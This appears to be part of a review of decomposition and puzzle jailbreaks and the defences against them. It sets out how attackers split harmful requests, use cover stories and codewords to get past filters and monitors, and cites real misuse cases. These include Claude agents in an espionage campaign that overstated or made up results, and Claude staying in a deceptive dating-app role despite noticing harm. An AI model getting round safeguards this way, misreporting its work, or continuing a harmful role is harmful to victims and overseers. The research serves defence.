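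More computing power doesn't help a safeguard when the attacker combines the answers elsewhere, because nothing the safeguard reads shows that they are being combined. A question about citrus juice in batter, for example, could just as well come from someone making orange muffins. Looking at many conversations together may not be enough either. Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) proved in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that a history of requests can't by itself show whose answers are being combined.

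## Reports from competitions and deployed systems

People have also tried split and disguised requests outside researchers' test sets, in public competitions and on commercial chatbots. A record of such an attempt can show that a method worked at least once, but it rarely shows why. It also rarely shows how often the method works, because nobody counts the failures or the successes that went unnoticed.

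### The HackAPrompt competition

The 2023 competition HackAPrompt is a partial exception because its organisers kept the failed attempts. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto and colleagues, 2023) describes about 600,000 prompts by more than 2,800 people from over 50 countries.

Entrants attacked ten small applications, such as a translation bot, that ran on GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or the open model FLAN-T5-XXL. They had to make the model write a set phrase or reveal a secret key from its instructions. Some applications blocked certain words, including one from the set phrase. Entrants earned more points for harder challenges and shorter prompts, and double points for succeeding against GPT-3.5. The prizes totaled $37,500.

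Entrants solved nine of the challenges within a few days, but nobody solved the tenth, which allowed only emojis. Of the 41,596 prompts that entrants formally submitted, 83.2% succeeded, compared with 7.7% of the 560,161 they tried on a practice page. The rates differ because most people submitted prompts they already knew worked, while the practice page also recorded every half-finished idea.

Payload splitting, in which the model joins strings into a request, appears in the competition's catalogue of techniques, but the results give little evidence of how well it worked. GPT-4 sorted 1,000 of the prompts by technique, and its labels matched the researchers' labels only about 75% of the time. Plain instructions appeared in almost every prompt. The next most common technique was either telling the model to ignore its earlier instructions or adding new instructions to them (the paper is inconsistent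 about which). Payload splitting was evidently not the most common technique, but the labels are too inaccurate to estimate its share precisely.

The rules also affected how often entrants split their prompts. Splitting can get a blocked word past a filter, but without a filter, it makes the prompt longer and lowers the score. Four challenges received most of the practice prompts, and two of them had word filters.

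The set phrase was harmless, so the models had no reason to refuse it. The competition tested prompt injection, and its results can't show whether a model will fulfill a harmful request it has pieced together. Schulhoff and colleagues reprint one example in which ChatGPT refused a hateful request when it was stated plainly but fulfilled it when the user split it into strings. However, the split version also asked ChatGPT to imitate a model without filters, so the splitting may not be why it complied.

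The results are also dated. When Schulhoff and colleagues reran successful prompts on a later version of GPT-3.5, many that had worked on the earlier version failed. They attributed this to OpenAI's updates.

### A guessing game with ChatGPT

In July 2025, the technology press gave some attention to a "guessing game" jailbreak that worked on GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. A researcher had submitted it the year before to 0DIN, a programme that pays people for reporting flaws in AI systems, and Figueroa (2025) described it in *ChatGPT Guessing Game Leads To Users Extracting Free Windows OS Keys*. The user asked the model to think of a string of characters and answer yes-or-no questions about it. When the user gave up, the rules of the game required the model to reveal the string, which was a working product key for Microsoft Windows.

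The keys, which were for home, professional and enterprise versions of Windows, hardly mattered in themselves. Figueroa notes that they were not unique and were common on public forums, which may be why the model did not treat them as sensitive. TechSpot reported that the bank Wells Fargo used one of them, but Figueroa's description suggests that this key was already public, which would make its disclosure less serious.

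In this attack, the user told the model what kind of string to choose, in lightly disguised wording, and only pretended to guess it. With our chatbot, the user would say "think of a real lemon cake recipe, let me guess it, and read it out when I give up". Because the user states the request inside a game, the attack is closer to role play. Despite its name, it was not a puzzle attack, since the model did not have to guess what the user wanted, as it does in Puzzler.

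Figueroa credits both the game and the disguised wording, but doesn't report testing either one alone. The safeguards sometimes blocked the attack, but restarting or rephrasing often got past them. Without a count of attempts, the success rate can't be calculated.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

The best-known field report of a split task is Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). In mid-September 2025, the company detected a group using its coding agent, Claude Code, to break into computer systems. Anthropic believes the Chinese state sponsored the group. The group had about 30 targets, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. It estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting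 a weakness, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results.

The attackers built a framework that divided each operation into technical tasks, such as scanning a network or checking whether a password worked, and passed them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation and the instances did not have the wider context. The framework tracked progress and combined the results across sessions. This was a decomposition attack, since the attackers never asked Claude to work out the goal from a set of clues.

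The attackers deceived Claude both by splitting up the work and by claiming to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role play the key to getting Claude to take part. Without such a story, some of the tasks in the report would look alarming, such as creating a hidden account for later access or sorting stolen data by its intelligence value. Claude also helped to divide up the work and kept its context over several days, so some instances probably saw much of the plan. They may have understood that they were breaking into a system and believed that they had permission. In that case, the false story explains their compliance better than the splitting does.

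Claude's results were also unreliable. They were often overstated and sometimes made up, and included passwords that didn't work and public information presented as a discovery. The attackers had to check them, so a log of completed tasks would overstate what the attackers achieved.

All of this comes from the company's own report, which names no victims and includes no technical traces, such as server addresses or malicious files, that other security teams could look for. Outsiders have no way to reproduce details like the 80% to 90% estimate, so they have good reason to question them. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, June 2026) added some detail about the intrusions and gave the group the maximum risk score of 100, but it is also an Anthropic study, so it doesn't independently confirm the account.

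### Split requests in threat reports

Company investigators have more evidence than a filter that reads one conversation. For example, they can link accounts that share internet infrastructure and read their histories together. The proof by Sun and colleagues doesn't rule this out, because the link between the accounts is evidence beyond the requests themselves.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) states that the company's models consistently refused outright malicious requests. Most of the hacking-related activity the company saw consisted of otherwise innocuous requests, whose results the users probably applied elsewhere. In one case study from that report, *Cyber Operation* (2025), ChatGPT refused direct requests from Russian-speaking criminals who were developing malware, so they asked for pieces of code that could also have legitimate uses.

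OpenAI could not verify what happened outside its platform, so it says only that the criminals "likely assembled" the pieces. It also found no evidence that the models gave them abilities they couldn't get from public sources. The case is good evidence that criminals ask for pieces separately when a model won't give them the whole thing, but it doesn't show that this helped them much.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, comes closer to comparing direct and split requests. An Iranian developer of malware and fake login pages used free accounts in 16 one-person organisations and broke projects into harmless-looking web-development tasks. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, openly malicious requests. The safeguards performed "less consistently" once the developer spread the work over smaller, later sessions.

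This is consistent with the experiments but can't replace them. Anthropic gives no refusal rate for the split work, and the "nine out of ten" figure comes from a single user and may be based on very few requests. The tasks were also not matched, since Claude should normally fulfil a request to build an ordinary web page.

The report describes other cases with the same pattern but gives no figures for them. A group in Yemen developing guidance software for rockets and missiles hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions so that no single session revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. A Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through other countries. Anthropic notes that such activity is hard to detect because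 each price enquiry or supplier search seems mundane by itself.

A Chinese company ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people, while the company told users that everyone was real. The instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion chatbot, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. In a small number of the conversations that Anthropic sampled, including some in which a user mentioned a serious illness or acute distress, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character, as models do in a self-reasoning exploit.

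This case shows that a deployed model can recognise harm that nobody has stated and fail to act on it. It was not a puzzle attack, because nobody had given Claude clues to solve. Claude may also have noticed only that the user was vulnerable, without inferring that the app was a fraud. The report does not show that Claude would have refused the same role if the company had openly described the scheme.

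### Why confirmed puzzle attacks are rare

None of these cases is clearly a puzzle attack, and confirmed misuse of this kind appears to be rare or nonexistent. Paid testers have used the method to get past Anthropic's filters, so it can work against commercial safeguards.

The most likely explanation is that attackers have easier methods, such as giving a cover story or prompting the model again. Google describes a user who asked its model Gemini to find weaknesses in a system that had already been broken into. Gemini declined at first, but helped after the user claimed to be in a capture-the-flag competition, in which people hack practice systems. The user relied on the same excuse for several weeks. In a Chinese surveillance case, Claude refused to write a report on people whom the authorities wanted to control, but wrote usable guidance after further prompting.

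Attackers can also switch to a different model. Anthropic found a platform for biology researchers that used a competitor's more permissive model for requests Claude would refuse. A researcher planning bird flu experiments used only Claude's weakest models because the filters on the stronger ones blocked the subject. These cases matter because biology's strict filters make it the field where one would most expect puzzle attacks.

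Puzzles are also poorly suited to much of the work in these reports, and are more useful for getting a single answer. Someone developing malware needs many rounds of corrections, and would have to disguise each new question or hope that the model keeps cooperating once the subject is clear.

Some puzzle attacks probably go unseen. Companies find many abusive accounts through automated detection, so investigators may never see an attack that gets past the detectors. The biology platform also hid its users' conversations by routing them through a service that kept no data. However, investigators found several projects that were spread over dozens of sessions, and the plain-text answer to a typical puzzle attack is easier to recognise than such a project. Investigators can also discover a puzzle in an account's history after catching the user for something else.

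It is harder to judge how much the companies leave out. Anthropic says it chose its most notable and novel cases and that they aren't typical misuse. It also publishes only a small sample of the techniques that Chinese AI companies used to extract Claude's reasoning. One of these companies sent more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and used the few that worked in a larger campaign. Puzzles could have been among the techniques without appearing in the report.

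Even large collections of cases may not record how a user got past a refusal. Guru and colleagues analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for hacking-related misuse, selected because the company knew enough about their activities. They sorted 13,873 observations using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of what attackers do to computer systems. They found "defense evasion" in 84.4% of the accounts, but this term refers to hiding from a victim's security software, not from Claude's safeguards. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) arranges its cases under headings such as romance scams and covert influence operations, so a scam that involved a puzzle jailbreak could easily be listed only as a scam.

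A company could settle much of this by taking a random sample of the misuse it detects and counting how often users used each method to get the model to help. The count would miss undetected attacks, but it would show whether puzzles are rare among all detected cases or only among the published ones.

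## Tests of defences

The detectors that Chang and colleagues tried on Puzzler mostly failed because they relied on the model to refuse. Some more promising defences train or instruct the model to check what the pieces of a prompt mean together. Others add a filter that reads the answer along with the prompt, or a monitor that reads a whole series of requests. Researchers have tested safety training, instructions and prompt-and-answer filters on puzzle attacks, but have tested the monitors only on decomposition attacks and prompt injections.

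### Safety training and its price

Fu and colleagues tested SafePATH and STAR-1, two training methods designed to make reasoning models safer, each already applied to the same small open model, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. They gave the original model and the two trained versions stated and split requests like those in the main comparison. They also used the harmless prompts of XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses too many questions that merely sound dangerous. For our chatbot, such a prompt might ask about lemon-scented floor polish.

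| Version | Stated: safe | Two pieces: safe | Three pieces: safe | Four pieces: safe | Average for split requests | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.0% | 29.0% | 26.3% | 47.5% | 34.2% | 1.6% |
| SafePATH | 100% | 78.0% | 84.0% | 85.0% | 82.3% | 41.2% |
| STAR-1 | 100% | 56.0% | 52.0% | 57.0% | 55.0% | 36.4% |

Both methods eliminated failures on stated requests, but the STAR-1 version still fulfilled 45% of the split ones. Learning to refuse a stated goal evidently doesn't ensure that a model refuses the same goal when it has to infer it. SafePATH did much better on split requests, but it refused two in five harmless questions of this kind, which few people would want in a chatbot.

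General reluctance could explain all of STAR-1's improvement on split requests. If the original model had refused 36.4% of all requests at random and otherwise behaved as before, its safety ratio on split requests would have been 1 − 0.658 × 0.636 ≈ 58%, slightly above STAR-1's 55.0%. The same calculation for SafePATH gives 61%, well below its actual 82.3%, so SafePATH seems to have made the model more selective. The comparison is rough because XSTest prompts are designed to sound dangerous, and neither version would refuse as many ordinary questions. A better control would use harmless goals split in the same way as the harmful ones.

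### Telling the model to check

Adding a system prompt takes much less effort than training. Fu and colleagues added one that asked the model to consider the potential harm of the combined information before answering. They tested it on split requests at all three text lengths and measured over-refusal on 100 harmless but sensitive questions, also at three lengths.

| Model | Split requests: safe without prompt | Safe with prompt | Harmless questions refused without prompt | Refused with prompt |
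|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 68% | 97% | 4.7% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 76% | 3.3% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78% | 99% | 2.3% | 13.3% |

The instruction gave the models no new knowledge, so they must already have been able to recognise most of these goals as harmful. This supports the idea that they often fail to check what they have inferred. The instruction could also have made them warier of all requests, as the extra refusals by GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2 suggest. That explanation fits GPT-4.1 less well, because that model became far safer on split requests without refusing more harmless questions.

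GPT-4.1 still fulfilled about a quarter of the split requests, and a third of those split into four pieces in the longest texts. The attack prompts were the same with and without the instruction, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who knew about the instruction could achieve. A similar reminder in the Puzzler rerun stopped every attack on Llama 2 7B but had no effect on Mistral or Vicuna, so an instruction that protects one model may not protect another. Raising the reasoning effort also made GPT-OSS-120B safer, but it made the model's reasoning longer.

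### Making the model name the goal

Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Mitigating Jailbreaks with Intent-Aware LLMs*, trained models to write down the intent behind every request before answering. Given the lemon cake riddle, a chatbot trained this way should first write that the user wants a lemon cake recipe and then refuse.

The training used 100 disguised harmful requests, each paired with its plain version. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, used both versions to explain the hidden intent and then wrote a safe response. The researchers added several times as many harmless examples in the same format, so that the model would learn to state every user's intent without treating this step as a reason to refuse.

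Intent-FT, which trains a model to analyse the intent of a request, greatly reduced the success of the prompt-rewriting jailbreak PAIR. Prompting a model to analyse the intent without training it was less reliable.

| Model | PAIR: no added defence | Prompted to analyse intent | Trained with Intent-FT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 32% | 19% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 99% | 89% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 98% | 60% | 40% |

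No attack in the study succeeded more than half the time against Intent-FT, though one reached 49% on Qwen. Only a harm score of 10 out of 10 counted as a success, so these rates exclude responses that gave only partial help. Yeo and colleagues also report that models with Intent-FT refused fewer harmless requests than models with the other defences they tried.

The study tested neither puzzle nor decomposition attacks. The method may help with puzzles, because it makes the model state a goal that Puzzler's prompt tells it not to state. But stating the goal isn't enough, since some models in *PUZZLED* named the harmful request and still carried it out. The method would have to teach the model to refuse after naming the goal, and the model would still have to solve the puzzle correctly.

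### Why the answer gives the puzzle away

A filter that runs outside the model doesn't rely on the model to refuse. Attackers beat Anthropic's filters, which checked prompts and answers separately, by splitting the request and disguising the answer. Cunningham and colleagues then built an exchange classifier, which checks the prompt and answer together.

A user might hide pieces of the words "lemon cake" in a long shopping list and tell the chatbot to join them. The prompt filter may not detect this, but the forbidden subject appears as soon as the chatbot starts its answer by assembling the words. An attacker can try to prevent this by telling the chatbot to write "sunbeam" for "lemon" and "pillow" for "cake". A filter that checks only the answer would then see instructions for grating a sunbeam into a pillow, whereas the exchange classifier also has the prompt, which explains the code.

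For the new filter, Cunningham and colleagues ran the old kind of prompt filter, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on the whole exchange. It needed no special training. It used 50% more compute than the old pair of filters because a larger model now processed the answers.

### Testing by paid attackers

The company offered people money to break each system, with a maximum reward of between $25,000 and $35,000. They had to find a way of asking that would work for eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An attack counted as a serious weakness if it got answers to at least six of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. The detail requirement excludes attacks that get past the filters but ruin the answer, as some ways of disguising a request do.

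| System | Attackers' queries | Serious weaknesses | Computing cost, old filters = 100 | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old prompt and answer filters | 695,000 | 13 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final version with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier had less than half as many serious weaknesses per query as the old filters, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would reveal about 4.2 weaknesses on average, and two or fewer about one time in five by chance. Allowing for uncertainty in the old rate raises that to about one in four, so the difference is only suggestive.

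The evidence is somewhat stronger for all three newer systems combined, which had 8 weaknesses in 993,000 queries. If reading the exchange made no difference, a result this favourable would occur about one time in twenty. But the underlying classifiers, the guarded model, the rewards and some of the questions changed too. The queries also aren't independent, since one skilled person may send thousands while developing a single attack.

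The attackers chose their own methods, and the totals don't separate split requests from other jailbreaks. The test therefore shows how well the systems withstood determined people in general, but not how much of the improvement came from catching reconstructed requests, which was the original reason for reading the exchange.

### Two stages and a probe

To reduce compute, Cunningham and colleagues had a small classifier read every exchange and pass suspicious ones to a larger classifier. Many false alarms are acceptable from the small classifier because it doesn't refuse anything itself. If it uses a third as much compute per exchange as the large one and passes on a tenth of exchanges, the two together use about 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times the compute needed to run the large one on everything. Newer models and more efficient software reduced compute further.

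No attack found through the bounty programme got the two-stage version to answer all eight questions at the required level of detail. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. A low count from paid testers therefore doesn't guarantee that a defence will stop stronger attackers.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the guarded model's activations. The model computes these anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. At each token, it estimates whether the exchange is harmful, and it averages its scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't cause a false alarm.

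Training such a probe is tricky because each label applies to a whole exchange. Recipes for lemon cake and banana bread may both start with "heat the oven", and the probe shouldn't learn that these words are half forbidden. During training, the error at token *t* therefore gets the weight

*w*ₜ = e^(*z*ₜ) / Σₛ e^(*z*ₛ),

where *z*ₜ is the averaged score at that token and the sum runs over all the scored tokens. If an exchange had only two scored tokens, with scores of −2 for the oven and 3 for the lemon peel, their weights would be 0.7% and 99.3%. The probe can then call the opening harmless with hardly any penalty, even though the exchange as a whole is harmful.

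When the probe passes an exchange to a larger classifier, the system combines their scores. In a test on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier bounty work, the combination caught more attacks than either did alone. Their errors were less similar than those of two ordinary classifiers, perhaps because the probe uses the model's internal state while the classifier uses only the text. A probe might respond to a goal that the model has inferred but not yet written, though the test didn't examine this.

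The final system ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025, in a trial that didn't affect users. It flagged 0.05% of queries, which isn't a pure false-alarm rate because the flagged queries include real attacks. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier. Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with the 0.38% reported for the first generation of filters, but their own rebuilt version of those filters refused only 0.073%, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe's clearest benefit is therefore how little compute it uses.

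Paid attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious weakness. At the two-stage version's rate, they would have found about 1.7 on average in the same number of queries, and one or none nearly half the time. The test is good evidence that the cheaper final system is about as hard to break as the two-stage version, but weak evidence that it is harder.

### Reading the whole sequence

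An exchange classifier can't catch a decomposition attack if every exchange is harmless on its own. When the requests come in one visible sequence, a monitor can reread the earlier ones each time a new one arrives. For example, a user might ask a kitchen agent to soften some butter, then line a loaf tin, then grate the peel of a yellow fruit. No request mentions a lemon cake, but a monitor that has read all three has good reason to suspect that the user is making one.

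*Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors* (2025) tested this idea on DecomposedHarm, a collection of 4,634 tasks for agents, image generators and chatbots, each with a version split into harmless-looking parts. The split versions succeeded 87% of the time on average against GPT-4o, but the paper describes guarding against them as "surprisingly easy". A small model with a carefully written prompt, used as a cumulative monitor, stopped 93% of the attacks. It outperformed alternatives including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%.

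*Monitoring LLM Agents for Sequentially Contextual Harm* reported less encouraging results. It split 50 harmful agent tasks into parts, which reduced GPT-4o's refusal rate from 50% to 10%. The best general-purpose model used as a monitor told harmful sequences from harmless ones with 86% accuracy. Simple prompt changes and groups of monitors didn't reliably help, and more capable models weren't automatically better monitors. Accuracy also fell sharply when the sequence contained unrelated tasks, whereas the DecomposedHarm monitor reportedly remained robust. The 86% accuracy isn't directly comparable with the DecomposedHarm monitor's share of stopped attacks, because only accuracy counts false alarms on harmless sequences.

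### An independent check

*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, October 2026) included false alarms and timing in its test. The test used 582 harmful and 583 harmless split agent tasks from DecomposedHarm. The open model Gemma 4 played the agent and its tools, turning the user's requests into full conversations.

They then marked a harm window in each harmful conversation. The window opens when the agent first commits to something harmful and closes when the agent carries out the overall goal. For the kitchen agent, it might open when the agent announces that it will grate the lemon and close when it puts the cake in the oven. A flag during the butter stage would be early, and one after the cake is baked would be late.

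The table shows five of the monitors, all run on Gemma 4. The last two columns give results when each monitor can flag at most 10% of the harmless conversations.

| Monitor | AUROC | Harmful conversations flagged | First flag inside harm window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| Reads everything, judges the tasks together | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| Reads everything, judges the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
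| One step extracts suspicious quotes, another scores them | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |
| A DecomposedHarm prompt, reads user and tool messages | 0.945 | 94% | 14% |

In DecomposedHarm, monitors that read the sequence flagged well over 90% of the attacks. They kept an AUROC of at least 0.90 even with a model of only 2 billion parameters.

The monitor that read one message at a time flagged 78% of the harmful conversations, so in most of them at least one of the agent's messages looked suspicious by itself. Many of the split tasks were evidently easier to recognise from the agent's actions than from the user's requests. Reading the whole sequence raised the share flagged by up to 17 percentage points. That gain is useful, but much smaller than one would expect if no single step revealed anything.

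Timing was much worse. At best, the first flag fell inside the harm window about half the time, and that figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same conversations they used for scoring. Almost all the other first flags were early, which still stops the attack. Of the 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected, many were on preparatory steps, but one came before anything harmful had appeared. Counting flags up to four messages before the window as correct raised the score by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they examined.

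Monitors also often flagged harmful requests that the agent refused. When the agent declined at the first harmful point, monitors that were supposed to judge its actions still flagged 28% to 48% of conversations on most models. A company might want to know about such users, but interrupting these conversations would prevent no harm.

The 10% limit on false alarms is generous too. If one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, 100,000 conversations contain 100 attacks. A monitor that flags 95% of attacks and 10% of harmless conversations would catch 95 attacks and raise about 9,990 false alarms, so fewer than one in a hundred flagged conversations would be an attack. That may be acceptable if a flag only triggers a second check, as in Anthropic's two-stage system, but not if it ends the conversation.

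Rereading everything also gets expensive in long conversations. If each of *N* messages has *m* tokens and the monitor rereads the conversation after every message, it reads

*m* × *N*(*N* + 1) / 2

tokens in total. For 70 messages of 100 tokens, that is 248,500 tokens, compared with 7,000 for a monitor that reads each message once. A small monitor can still be cheap, but its cost grows much faster than the conversation.

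The benchmark also has limits, because one model wrote all the agents' replies and tool results, and language models marked where the harm began. Two of them chose exactly the same message in 67.5% of the 40 conversations both labelled. Their disagreement affects the timing scores more than the finding that monitors can usually tell harmful conversations from harmless ones.

### Linking scattered requests

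All these monitors need access to the earlier requests. If an attacker spreads the requests across separate sessions, the defender first has to find the ones that belong together. Liao and colleagues trained a small search model to retrieve earlier questions that serve the same hidden goal, even if their wording and subject differ. A guard model then judges the new question together with the retrieved ones. The search model found related questions better than much larger general-purpose models did.

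Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TwinGate*, tested a similar idea on a stream of anonymous requests from many users. TwinGate turns each request into a list of numbers and compares it with the lists stored for earlier requests. Training makes the lists for the pieces of a harmful goal more alike and keeps the lists for harmless requests different from them. A question about acid in batter could then match an earlier one about glazing a loaf, although the two share hardly any words. A second, untrained comparison looks for near-copies of earlier requests and gives them the same verdict as before, which helps prevent false alarms on repeated harmless questions.

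TwinGate caught at least one piece of about 76% of the harmful goals while flagging fewer than 0.2% of harmless requests. In one run, it first blocked the attacker at piece 2.65 on average, after the attacker had already received one or two answers. A live attacking program succeeded about 99% of the time without the defence and 9% with it, and attackers who knew how the system worked succeeded at most 18% of the time. The system can handle more than 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, but it has to keep a large store of users' requests, which is a privacy drawback.

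In the same test, a monitor of the DecomposedHarm type flagged more than 10% of harmless requests, but it was built to follow one conversation and here received all users' requests mixed together. TwinGate's measured false-alarm rate may underestimate the rate in professional use, because Sun and colleagues removed harmless requests that a guard model classified as unsafe, and those are the most likely to resemble an attack. Linking requests by subject also can't establish that one person is combining the answers, as the formal results on unlinkable identities show.

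None of these sequence monitors has been tested on a true puzzle attack. The steps in DecomposedHarm are in plain language, so a small monitor can follow them without solving a riddle. If a user spread the lemon cake clues over several messages, the monitor would see every clue but might not work out the answer, even if the larger chatbot could. Testing these monitors on the split requests from Fu and colleagues, along with harmless requests split in the same way, would show whether a small monitor can reconstruct the requests that the model it guards can.
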